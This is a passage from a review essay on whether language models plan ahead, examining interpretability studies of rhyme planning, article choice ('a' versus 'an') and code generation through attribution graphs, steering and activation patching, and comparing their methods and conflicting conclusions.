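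It is not obvious why activating the "green" feature near the end of the line has no effect. Perhaps the feature represents the word without directly promoting it, and the attention heads at the end of the line retrieve planned words specifically from the line break. The original graphs cannot confirm this because they take attention patterns as given.

### The words in between

The experiments so far concern forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built another graph, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the line.

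The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a", and these in turn promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced the comparison "like a starving" with "a powerful", a transition that suited "habit". This is the best evidence in the study that the planned word affects the words leading up to it. The connection between the features could, by itself, reflect a loose association, because many things besides rabbits can follow "like a".

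The researchers then repeated their earlier interventions and had the model rewrite the whole second line, sampling 500 lines for each experiment. The endings changed as before, and so did the structure of the lines leading up to them. A reader who saw only the finished lines would have had no reason to suspect an intervention, except where the new word failed to rhyme.

To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" separately into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it originally followed a line about the silver moon and its gentle light with one ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described the path of "a lone white rabbit". In both versions, the earlier words in the line prepare for the ending.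 A meadow is naturally described as green, and "lone white" suits an animal better than the night.

Other successes are less convincing. After a first line about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before the last word leads to it. The 70% figure measures how often the injected word becomes the last word, not how often the rest of the line adapts to it. A stricter test would remove the last word from the new line, turn off the steering, and check whether the model is more likely to choose the injected word there than at the end of the original line.

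One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". If the 70% figure includes lines like this, it slightly overstates how often the exact word appeared. The line also suggests that the injected feature carries the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

### Planned words in about half the poems

The 70% is also weak evidence of how often the model plans when nobody interferes. It shows that the network can use a word at the line break as a target, even when researchers put the word there. Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for words the model had planned itself in about half of the poems they investigated.

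They offer two explanations for the other half, but their data cannot distinguish between them. The transcoder may have no features for some planned words, or the model may not always plan. Even 30 million features do not cover every concept a model might represent, and the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues call this "dark matter", and show a prompt with scrambled spelling where error nodes made up nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words. A model could therefore plan a rhyme without the plan appearing in the graph's readable features.

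Finding a planned word and showing that it changes the line is good evidence of a plan, but because of this gap, failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none. "About half" is therefore best read as the share of poems in which this transcoder revealed a candidate. The model could have had one in many more.

### Selected examples and unstated strengths

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their paper presents selected success cases. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the cases "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a certain context without showing how common it is. One well-tested example is enough to show that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not that models usually write verse this way, let alone other kinds of text.

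In the discussion of Anthropic's announcement, one of the researchers guessed that models plan like this much more generally because it is useful in so many contexts. For example, a Python programmer can declare a function's return type in its first line, before writing the code that produces the result. The guess is plausible, but the experiments on couplets don't test whether models plan in other contexts.

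Another concern is how strongly the researchers had to steer the model. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that Lindsey and colleagues reported no numerical steering strength for the rabbit experiment and no baseline probability to compare the result with. They tested different positions in only one poem and chose the injected feature by hand. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, replacing one injected feature with another changed the effect from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 33,860.

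Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strengths in general as "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often failed to change the output, so they used negative multiples of its normal value, and they often activated new features far more strongly than ordinary text does. They also tried the intervention at different layers and used the one with the largest effect. They say strong settings are needed because a group of features captures only part of a mechanism. If other features or error nodes also carry "rabbit", removing the known part leaves the rest in place, so the researchers have to overcompensate.

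This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the altered network still works as it normally does. A very strong signal could force a word into the line through a route that the model rarely uses. There is some evidence against this, since the same signal had no effect elsewhere in the couplet, and a badly disrupted network would be unlikely to write lines as good as many of the new ones. Reporting the effect at several strengths, including the levels at which the features occur naturally, would give stronger evidence.

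### Attention, and a model that outsiders cannot open

The rabbit graph shows information passing from the line break to the end of the second line, but not why the attention heads attended to the line break. The method can't explain this because it freezes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations, and say that it makes the graphs essentially useless for some prompts. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it had recognised the right option.

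Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a partial solution. The score that a head gives to an earlier position depends on the hidden states at both positions,

$$\text{score}=x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the hidden state at the position doing the looking, $x_k$ is the one at the earlier position, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's learned weights. If each hidden state is a sum of features plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. In the multiple-choice example, they found that certain heads looked for positions with a "correct answer" feature. When they suppressed that feature on option B and activated it on another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

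For the couplet, a similar analysis could show whether the model retrieves "rabbit" at the end of the line because something marks the line break as the place for a planned ending. The analysis would still be incomplete, because attention heads divide a fixed amount of weight among all earlier positions. Explaining why a head attends to one position therefore also means explaining why it attends less to the others, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the features responsible for that.

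Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are both proprietary, which is the hardest limit for outsiders to get around. As Jacopin notes, nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the experiment from start to finish. But the method is public. Ameisen and colleagues published instructions for training cross-layer transcoders and estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on a single high-end processor. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since described replications and extensions of the graph method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

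The method is easier to reproduce than the original result, in which the model planned the rhyme word "rabbit" before starting the line. Hanna and Ameisen, the latter of whom also worked on the original study, found that the open models they examined begin the second line of a couplet "with little planning".

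## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun not yet written

A couplet is a hard test of planning because the model has to prepare for the rhyme over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen began with a much shorter case. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant", and the right article depends on the first sound of a noun the model has not written yet. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant", that representation meets their conditions for both forward and backward planning. This is about the smallest test that can meet both conditions, because only one word separates the prompt from the noun.

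### Small models find the noun but write "a"

Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their dataset contained 458 short descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which call for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt started with one completed description, such as "Someone who provides treatment for physical or mental conditions is a therapist", to show the model what kind of answer to give.

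Every model chose "a" for more than 80% of the nouns that need it. The two smallest always chose "a", even for nouns that need "an". The 4B and 8B models chose "an" correctly some of the time, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

When the researchers supplied the correct article, the small models generally wrote the intended noun in more than 60% of cases, so the difficulty of the nouns does not explain their failures. The models either had not found the noun before writing the article or did not use it to choose the article.

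### Removing and boosting the noun

Attribution graphs traced back from the article suggest how the 14B model chooses the right one. At the word "is", features that represent accountants activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen searched for such planning features automatically across the whole dataset. They counted a feature if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned noun (or its first part) or responded to that noun in at least five of its ten most activating passages.

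They then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. For nouns that need "an", zeroing made the correct article less likely and multiplying made it much more likely. Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

The zeroing result is the more convincing of the two because zeroing, unlike the interventions on the "rabbit" couplet, keeps every feature within its normal range.

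The interventions also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have the same mechanism but that it is unreliable. They had far fewer active planning features when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The 14B model had many active whether it was right or wrong, and the two smallest models seldom had any.

### Why the effects appear on "an"

For nouns that need "a", both interventions had almost no effect. The likely reason is that "a" is much more common in English, so a model will write it unless something favours "an". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with no information about the noun gives "a" a probability of 95% and "an" 5%, and that a planning feature multiplies the odds of the matching article by 57. For "accountant", the odds of "an" against "a" become

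$$\frac{5}{95}\times 57 = 3,$$

which is a probability of 75%. Removing the feature lowers it to 5%. For "therapist", the feature raises the probability of "a" from 95% to 99.9%, so removing it makes little difference.

Smaller and older models show the same bias. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* reports that even GPT-2 Large predicts "an" too rarely, and that prompts where "an" was the top prediction were surprisingly hard to find. The bias also limits what the Qwen-3 experiment can establish. A model that writes "a therapist" may have represented the word "therapist" in advance, but the "a" is no evidence that it used that representation.

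### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Two further tasks have the same structure:

| Choice | Example | Next word | Planned word | Success of the 14B model on the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | Over 80% |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 100% |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | At most 60% |

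The results for "is" and "are" largely match those for the articles. The two smallest models fail on "is", the 4B model scores just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models are always right. Features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is", and changing them affects only the sentences that need "is". The effect could again be limited to these sentences because "is" is the less common answer, but the models also have more planning features for 1 than for higher numbers.

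The Spanish task mostly failed. The models had few planning features for the nouns, and some of these features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Changing the features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not good enough at Spanish.

The result was clearer in Chinese, a language in which the models perform better. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "four head of cattle". In a test with only ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for one noun and activated those for another. The largest model then switched to the second noun's measure word about half the time. Planning for a noun therefore extends beyond English articles, but a model that does it for one kind of agreement may not do it for another.

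### Does the noun promote "an" directly?

Planning may not be the only explanation for these results. The "accountant" feature could happen to raise the score of "an" directly, while some general mechanism raises the scores of both "a" and "an" wherever an article is needed. Together they would produce the right article without any intermediate step from noun to article.

To test whether the planning features affect the output directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. In another test, they activated planning features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. A direct effect may therefore contribute to the result but cannot explain all of it. The stories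 also provide evidence for forward planning, unlike the main interventions, which measured only the article.

The intermediate step may be the noun's first sound. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the models' vectors for individual tokens to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". In all the training words, such as "banana" and "apple", the first letter matched the sound. The classifier still got nearly all the exceptions right, such as "hour" and "university", so the vectors contain information about sound as well as spelling.

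Kim and Lee then looked at the hidden state from which the model predicts the article. A linear map from this state included the coming word in its top five guesses about 90% of the time. When they altered the state along the direction for that word's first sound, the model switched articles in 84–90% of cases at the best layers. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the two figures were 82% and 86%, respectively.

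The switch is weaker evidence than it looks from these numbers. By the last layers, the hidden state already contains the model's choice of article, and "an" is a good clue that the next word starts with a vowel. The map could have learned to rely on this clue, so its direction for a vowel sound could partly be the direction for "an". Steering worked only in late layers, which fits this explanation. Kim and Lee also did not report whether the noun changed along with the article.

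### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", which would not count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", a phrase the model is much less likely to have stored as a unit.

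This argument is reasonable but isn't a test, and the researchers' other results are better evidence. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could produce the number without the matching verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30–40% of cases, which would be surprising if they had stored the noun only together with its article.

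The best evidence comes from words that Kim and Lee invented. They sampled 500 artificial token vectors that resembled those of real nouns, removed the part along the sound direction $d$ to leave $\tilde z$, and added back a chosen amount:

$$z(\alpha)=\tilde z+\alpha d.$$

They placed each invented noun in a Chinese sentence, where nothing indicates an English article, and asked the models to translate it. Almost all the nouns received "a" when $\alpha$ was set to the value typical of consonants, and most received "an" when it was set to the value typical of vowels. The models cannot have stored "an" together with a noun that did not exist during training. This answers the objection for the choice of article, but the noun was already in the prompt, so the models did not have to come up with it.

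### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with one-word answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair, they subtracted the average hidden state for one noun's questions from the average for the other's. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer and one position near the end of a new question. The best position was usually the question's last word, but for some models it was the question mark.

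In all 23 models, steering shifted answers toward the article that fit the new noun and made the new noun more common. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, however, the new noun appeared much less often than when a question asked for it. Steering was easier on neutral questions that either noun could answer.

Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's, where only the largest model reliably chose "an". Maar and colleagues measured a shift in frequency, which is easier to achieve than a correct choice without help. They also began every prompt with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the models had just seen both articles.

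The steering vector might also have changed the article directly, rather than by changing the planned noun. All the questions about eyes lead to "an" and all those about hearts to "a", so the difference between them could include a preference for one article. Steering from "eye" to "ear" would be a useful control because both take "an", so the noun should change but the article should not.

A smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B comes closer to separating the two explanations. In one example, Maar and colleagues asked the model how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". Steering the model toward 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone could not have changed the number, so the steering vector must have carried information about the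 answer.

That is good evidence for planning in this example, but steering rarely worked so well. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9% of the time. Where the answer was 1, steering toward 3 changed the verb to "are" in about half of cases but never changed the number, as we would expect if the vector affected the verb directly.

### Planning in code

Programs contain similar choices, because an early symbol can commit the writer to what follows. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to 60 simple Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. To count as a plan, a feature for a later token also had to affect the code leading up to it. By this standard, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, while the other 36 received neither label. Nainani and colleagues set aside cases where the later token already appeared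 in the prompt or where steering made the output nonsensical.

In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. The solution ends in `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where `[1]` selects the second element because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The comma has the same role here as "an", since it leads into something the model has yet to write.

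Another example shows that the test can mislabel a feature. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, using the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral", and a model that reads from left to right could not yet have known which formula it would need, so the feature cannot have represented a plan for that formula, even though suppressing the feature changed the program.

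The base version of the model, without instruction tuning, provided better evidence on the same task. It got the formula wrong, and had features for a minus sign that competed with those for "2". When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. Random damage to a network is much more likely to break a program than to repair one, so the minus-sign features probably helped steer the model toward the wrong answer.

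## Testing rhyme planning on open models

Four studies from 2026 looked for planning of the kind behind the "rabbit" couplet in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and they reached widely different conclusions. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters upward. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models they tested seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relies on the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to hold its plan, and Jacopin found no such reliance in small models. The studies tested different models, but much of the disagreement arises because they also altered different positions and counted different things as planning.

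### Steering toward another rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any open model without a transcoder. They chose ten rhyme families, groups of words such as "king" and "ring" that all rhyme with one another, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 of these lines to compute steering vectors and the other 20 to test them. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they used the same kind of vector as in their article experiments, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over a family's lines:

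$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\left(\bar h_B-\bar h_A\right).$$

Averaging cancels much of the variation between lines and keeps the differences between the two families, especially in sound. The researchers added the vector at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, then let the model write the second line. For each model, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

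In nearly all of the 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model produced a correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were models that already rhymed poorly, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

Hanna and Ameisen steered with transcoder features instead. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not recall a famous couplet, and tested the same five smaller Qwen-3 models as in the article task. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. These models represent the vowel and final consonant of a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features, so the researchers searched for features that respond to short word fragments with the same vowel or ending. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and activated those from another couplet at seven times their usual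 strength. The 8B and 14B models then wrote the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counts as a rhyme. The search missed some rhyme features, which may have lowered these figures.

Both experiments show that hidden states at the end of the first line help determine the rhyme. This is limited evidence of planning, because the last word of the first line is also the word the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvised its ending would still need to use the sound of "stayed" to write "laid", so altering that sound would change its rhyme too. Hanna and Ameisen count their result as forward planning because the rhyme features cause a later word. But a feature for "-ayed" that is active on "stayed" may only represent a word the model has already read.

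### Two tests of the words in between

Backward planning also requires the middle of the line to suit the new ending. In one example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B followed the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered the model toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new middle seems to lead up to "light", and the two studies would check this differently.

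Maar and colleagues delete the first line, turn off the steering and remove the last word of the second line, which leaves "Soaring above bathed in a golden". The model then supplies the last word again, and they count how often it belongs to the target rhyme family. The remaining text has no earlier line to rhyme with, so only the middle of the line can favour "light". Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and keep steering toward the new rhyme. They give the model either the original middle or the new one, and check whether the new middle leads to the new rhyme more often.

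Let $c_0$ be the original middle, "Soaring above where true joy will", and $c_1$ the new one. If $R$ is the event that the line ends on the new rhyme, $f$ is the first line and $s$ is the steering, the two comparisons are

$$P(R\mid c_1)\ \text{ against }\ P(R\mid c_0)$$

when the first line and the steering are gone, and

$$P(R\mid f,c_1,s)\ \text{ against }\ P(R\mid f,c_0,s)$$

when both remain. (In practice, Maar and colleagues compare the rate with an average over rhyme families that the first line did not call for, instead of with one original line.)

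The two studies got opposite results. In one study, all 23 models scored above chance when they supplied the last word without the first line, and steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme. In the other, Hanna and Ameisen found that steered models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either middle. Both studies included Qwen-3, so a difference in model family cannot explain the disagreement.

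One explanation is that strong steering can hide the influence of the middle. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without the first line or steering "where true joy will" leads to a word like "light" 1% of the time and "bathed in a golden" does so 50% of the time. If steering multiplies the odds of the new rhyme by 1,000, the two figures become

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{99}\times 1000}{1+\tfrac{1}{99}\times 1000}\approx 91\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1000}{1+1000}\approx 99.9\%.$$

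The gap has shrunk from 49 percentage points to 9. Hanna and Ameisen's models reached the new rhyme only about 40% of the time on average, so steering cannot have been this strong in every couplet. It may have produced the new rhyme after either middle in some couplets and after neither in others, which would also give equal averages. Results for each couplet could show whether this happened.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested both middles with the first line in place but without steering. The model produced the original rhyme in nearly 100% of cases after the original middle and in about 60% after the steered one. This could mean that the original middle suited the original rhyme better. But the researchers point out that they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, so the figure for the original middle was bound to be high.

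Supplying the last word without the first line is therefore the more sensitive test, but it is also easier to pass without planning. Lines that end on "night" or "light" are often about darkness and light, so a vector averaged over them can carry that topic as well as the sound. If the topic leads the model to write "golden", "light" may follow without any plan to rhyme. To steer toward a single word, Maar and colleagues computed a vector from couplets ending on "night" and couplets ending on "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. On the one prompt they describe, the vector changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for particular words may emerge only in larger models.

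The test also doesn't show how early the preparation starts. If "golden" alone makes "light" likely, a line can pass even though the model selected its ending only one word in advance. The two studies agree more on timing than in their overall conclusions. Maar and colleagues found that rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B affected the output only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in Qwen-3 14B that promote a specific word shortly before it appears, such as one for "night" that is active before the phrase "in the night".

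They activated such features while the models continued children's stories. When they activated a feature for "dream", for example, one story continued with a boy who "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to it. The two studies provide evidence that these models prepare the ending over the last few words of a line, but little evidence that they choose an ending and then build the whole line toward it.

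### A rhyme stored at the line break

Ma and Rui tested the line break separately from the rhyme word, first with probes and then with activation patching. The line break has no sound of its own, so if its hidden state determines the rhyme, the network must have moved information there before writing the second line.

The probes predicted the word at the end of the second line, on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes that predicted the eighth token ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did much better. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the next token grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, it was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, but not in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

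For patching, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched hidden states from one prompt into the other and counted how often the rhyme changed to match. These are the results for some of the models when they replaced the hidden states at every layer of one position:

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
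|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, influence over the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break partway through the network. When the researchers patched the hidden state at one layer at a time, changing the rhyme word was effective only up to around layer 30. Changing the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33, with a wide 95% interval (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs. At the rhyme word, inserting a hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather hardly ever produced the other rhyme, so general disruption does not explain the patching results.

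Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, three of which attend from the line break almost exclusively to the rhyme word. When they changed only what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the other rhyme appeared 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got from replacing the whole hidden state. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect. This makes it much more plausible that the model normally uses this route, because the change gave the heads only what they would have read from a different rhyme word. But the prompts already contained the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui did not check whether the remaining words suited the new rhyme, so their result shows an effect on the line's ending but does not establish backward planning.

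Maar and colleagues found the same exception with steering. Steering at the rhyme word affected all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so the two studies are consistent.

Even Gemma 3 27B does not depend entirely on the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model could still complete couplets well when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both. The last words were easiest to recover from the rest of the line when they blocked neither. Direct attention to the rhyme word would also explain why replacing the line break failed to change the rhyme in about a third of cases.

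In Gemma 2 9B, they found part of the mechanism that carries the information forward. Two attention heads attend to both the rhyme word and the line break while the model writes the second line. After a line about a house of "reddish brick", the model normally preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain" at a certain point, by a difference of 2.6 in the scores for the first words. Steering toward "rain" reversed this to 5.48 in the other direction. When the researchers left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering, the difference was 4.61. The heads therefore accounted for

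$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)}\approx 89\%$$

of the effect. Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. Four examples are too few to tell how general this circuit is, but they do connect the altered line break to words before the rhyme.

A feature in the same model fits this account. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line that ends on such a word. It does not respond to the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to line breaks, and that model cannot be steered at line breaks either.

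At the line break, these Gemma models may store only a sound to match. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the particular words "rabbit" and "habit" there. For the open models, most of the evidence concerns whole rhyme families, and the experiment with "night" and "light" is the main sign that they represent anything more specific.

### Looking back when the rhyme is due

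A model can also rhyme without storing anything at the line break, by attending to the word it has to rhyme with only when the second line is about to end. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of this kind in the larger Qwen-3 models. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the position. The network then copies the rhyme sound forward.

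The researchers tested the parts of this circuit separately. Early in the second line, they strengthened the features for an approaching line end, and all but the smallest model then wrote a rhyming word more than two tokens sooner than usual. The models sometimes wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets that the models had all rhymed correctly before. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. The lines remained fluent, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models.

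This explains how a model can respond strongly to a changed rhyme word while doing little backward planning. It also fits the patching results for Qwen-3, where the rhyme word remained influential and the line break did not. But where a model stores the rhyme does not determine when it uses it. Gemma 3 27B could store a sound at the line break and use it only for the last word. Another model could attend directly to the rhyme word from the start of the second line and choose every later word to suit it. Replacing the hidden state at the line break cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to examine when the second line starts to depend on the rhyme.

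Hanna and Ameisen found that steering the rhyme features in the 8B and 14B models changed the middle of the line more than random sampling does. The two smallest models showed no such difference. The result for the larger models is some evidence that their rhyme features affect earlier words as well as the last one. However, the researchers could not show that the new words fit the new rhyme better.

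### The line break in small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) at first reported a replication of the Claude experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt was a four-line poem missing only its last word. For one poem, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, "-out", and activated one for "around", intervening at one token of the prompt at a time. The probability of "around" rose from about one in 20 million to 46% when the intervention was at the last token, and stayed flat when it was at any other token.

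As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position, but here that position was the last token of the prompt. This token comes immediately before the missing word, so the added signal can reach the output without passing through any plan. In a July 2026 note, Jacopin corrected the claim and added that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

The September study, *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this more thoroughly on four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their strongest effect at the last token, but they raised the probability of their own words to 0.3% at most, compared with 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama for the rhyme features. The position of the effect therefore mainly reflects where a signal has the shortest path to the output, and only the size of the effect is specific to the rhyme.

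Jacopin then ended the prompts at a line break and had the models write the whole next line, so that they had something to plan. Steering at the line break had a strong effect that faded quickly. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, "around" was the first word in 703 of 720 lines with steering and in none without it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

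A simple count of rhymes would have been misleading. The number of lines that ended on a word like "around" or "found" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but a line that starts with "around" sometimes repeats it or continues with similar words. Among lines in which the injected word did not appear, such endings fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin made this stricter count after seeing the data, but the registered measure also showed no reliable shift in rhyme in any of the models.

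These tests could still have missed a plan that the chosen features do not capture. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act directly on the output. The final experiment avoided this problem by using activation patching, which requires no features. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and the model had to write a fourth line that rhymed with it. Jacopin replaced the hidden states at the line break, at every layer, with those from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.12$).

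The design could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so the result rules out a large effect. The rate could not have reached 100%, because only about 30% of the model's lines rhymed with the third line of their own poem, with or without the replacement. But if the line break had controlled the rhyme, a good part of that 30% should have switched. The replaced states did differ between the two poems, so the line break held some information about the rhyme word that the model did not use to choose its rhyme.

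Only Gemma 2 2B was good enough at this form of poem for the patching test, so the result provides little evidence about the other three models and none about larger ones. It also doesn't show whether the model plans from information that stays at the rhyme word. Jacopin therefore describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

### How the four verdicts compare

| Study | Models | Tool | Position altered | Forward planning | Backward planning |
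|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering with average differences | Rhyme word or line break | Yes, in all models | Yes, but weaker in small models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6B–14B | Transcoder features | End of the first line | Yes, mainly at 8B and 14B | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and patching | Rhyme word and line break, separately | From the line break, only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
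| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B–2.6B | Cross-layer transcoder features; patching in one model | Every prompt token, with a focus on the line break | Not found at the line break | Not tested separately |

The studies sometimes describe one another inaccurately. Jacopin writes that Hanna and Ameisen "reproduce rhyme planning on Qwen3 models" with cross-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders that each cover one layer, and they concluded that these models use little planning when completing couplets, though they did find forward planning from rhyme features in the larger models.

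The results on the line break hardly conflict. Studies found a clear effect there in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but not in any other open model. The main conflict is over backward planning, where the two tests give different results even for the same model family.

### Size, tuning and method as explanations

Larger models generally rhyme more reliably, and in Qwen-3 they also respond better to steered rhyme features. But size alone does not explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Within Gemma 3, there seems to be a size threshold, because only the 27B model uses it. Something about the design or training of the Gemma models probably contributes, but nobody has identified what. Jacopin's models were all too small to test whether the effect appears with scale.

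Tokenization may help explain why steering at the line break worked much better in the two Gemma models than in the other models, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Ma and Rui note that Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the following line break as a single token, while Gemma keeps them apart. However, the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, and steering still worked much better in the Gemma models.

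Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better than base models and score higher on the study's planning measures. Tuning may strengthen backward planning, or it may simply make models more likely to write a proper couplet when the prompt asks for one. The two Gemma models use the line break even without tuning, since steering there worked in both their base and tuned versions. Jacopin tested only base models, which may have made good rhymes rarer but probably does not explain why the line break had no effect.

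The choice of features could explain the weak results in the two studies that steered with transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen's search found only some of the rhyme features, and Jacopin's search favoured features that write a word immediately. But the choice of features cannot explain why patching the line break had no effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, because patching replaces the entire hidden state, including anything the features don't capture.

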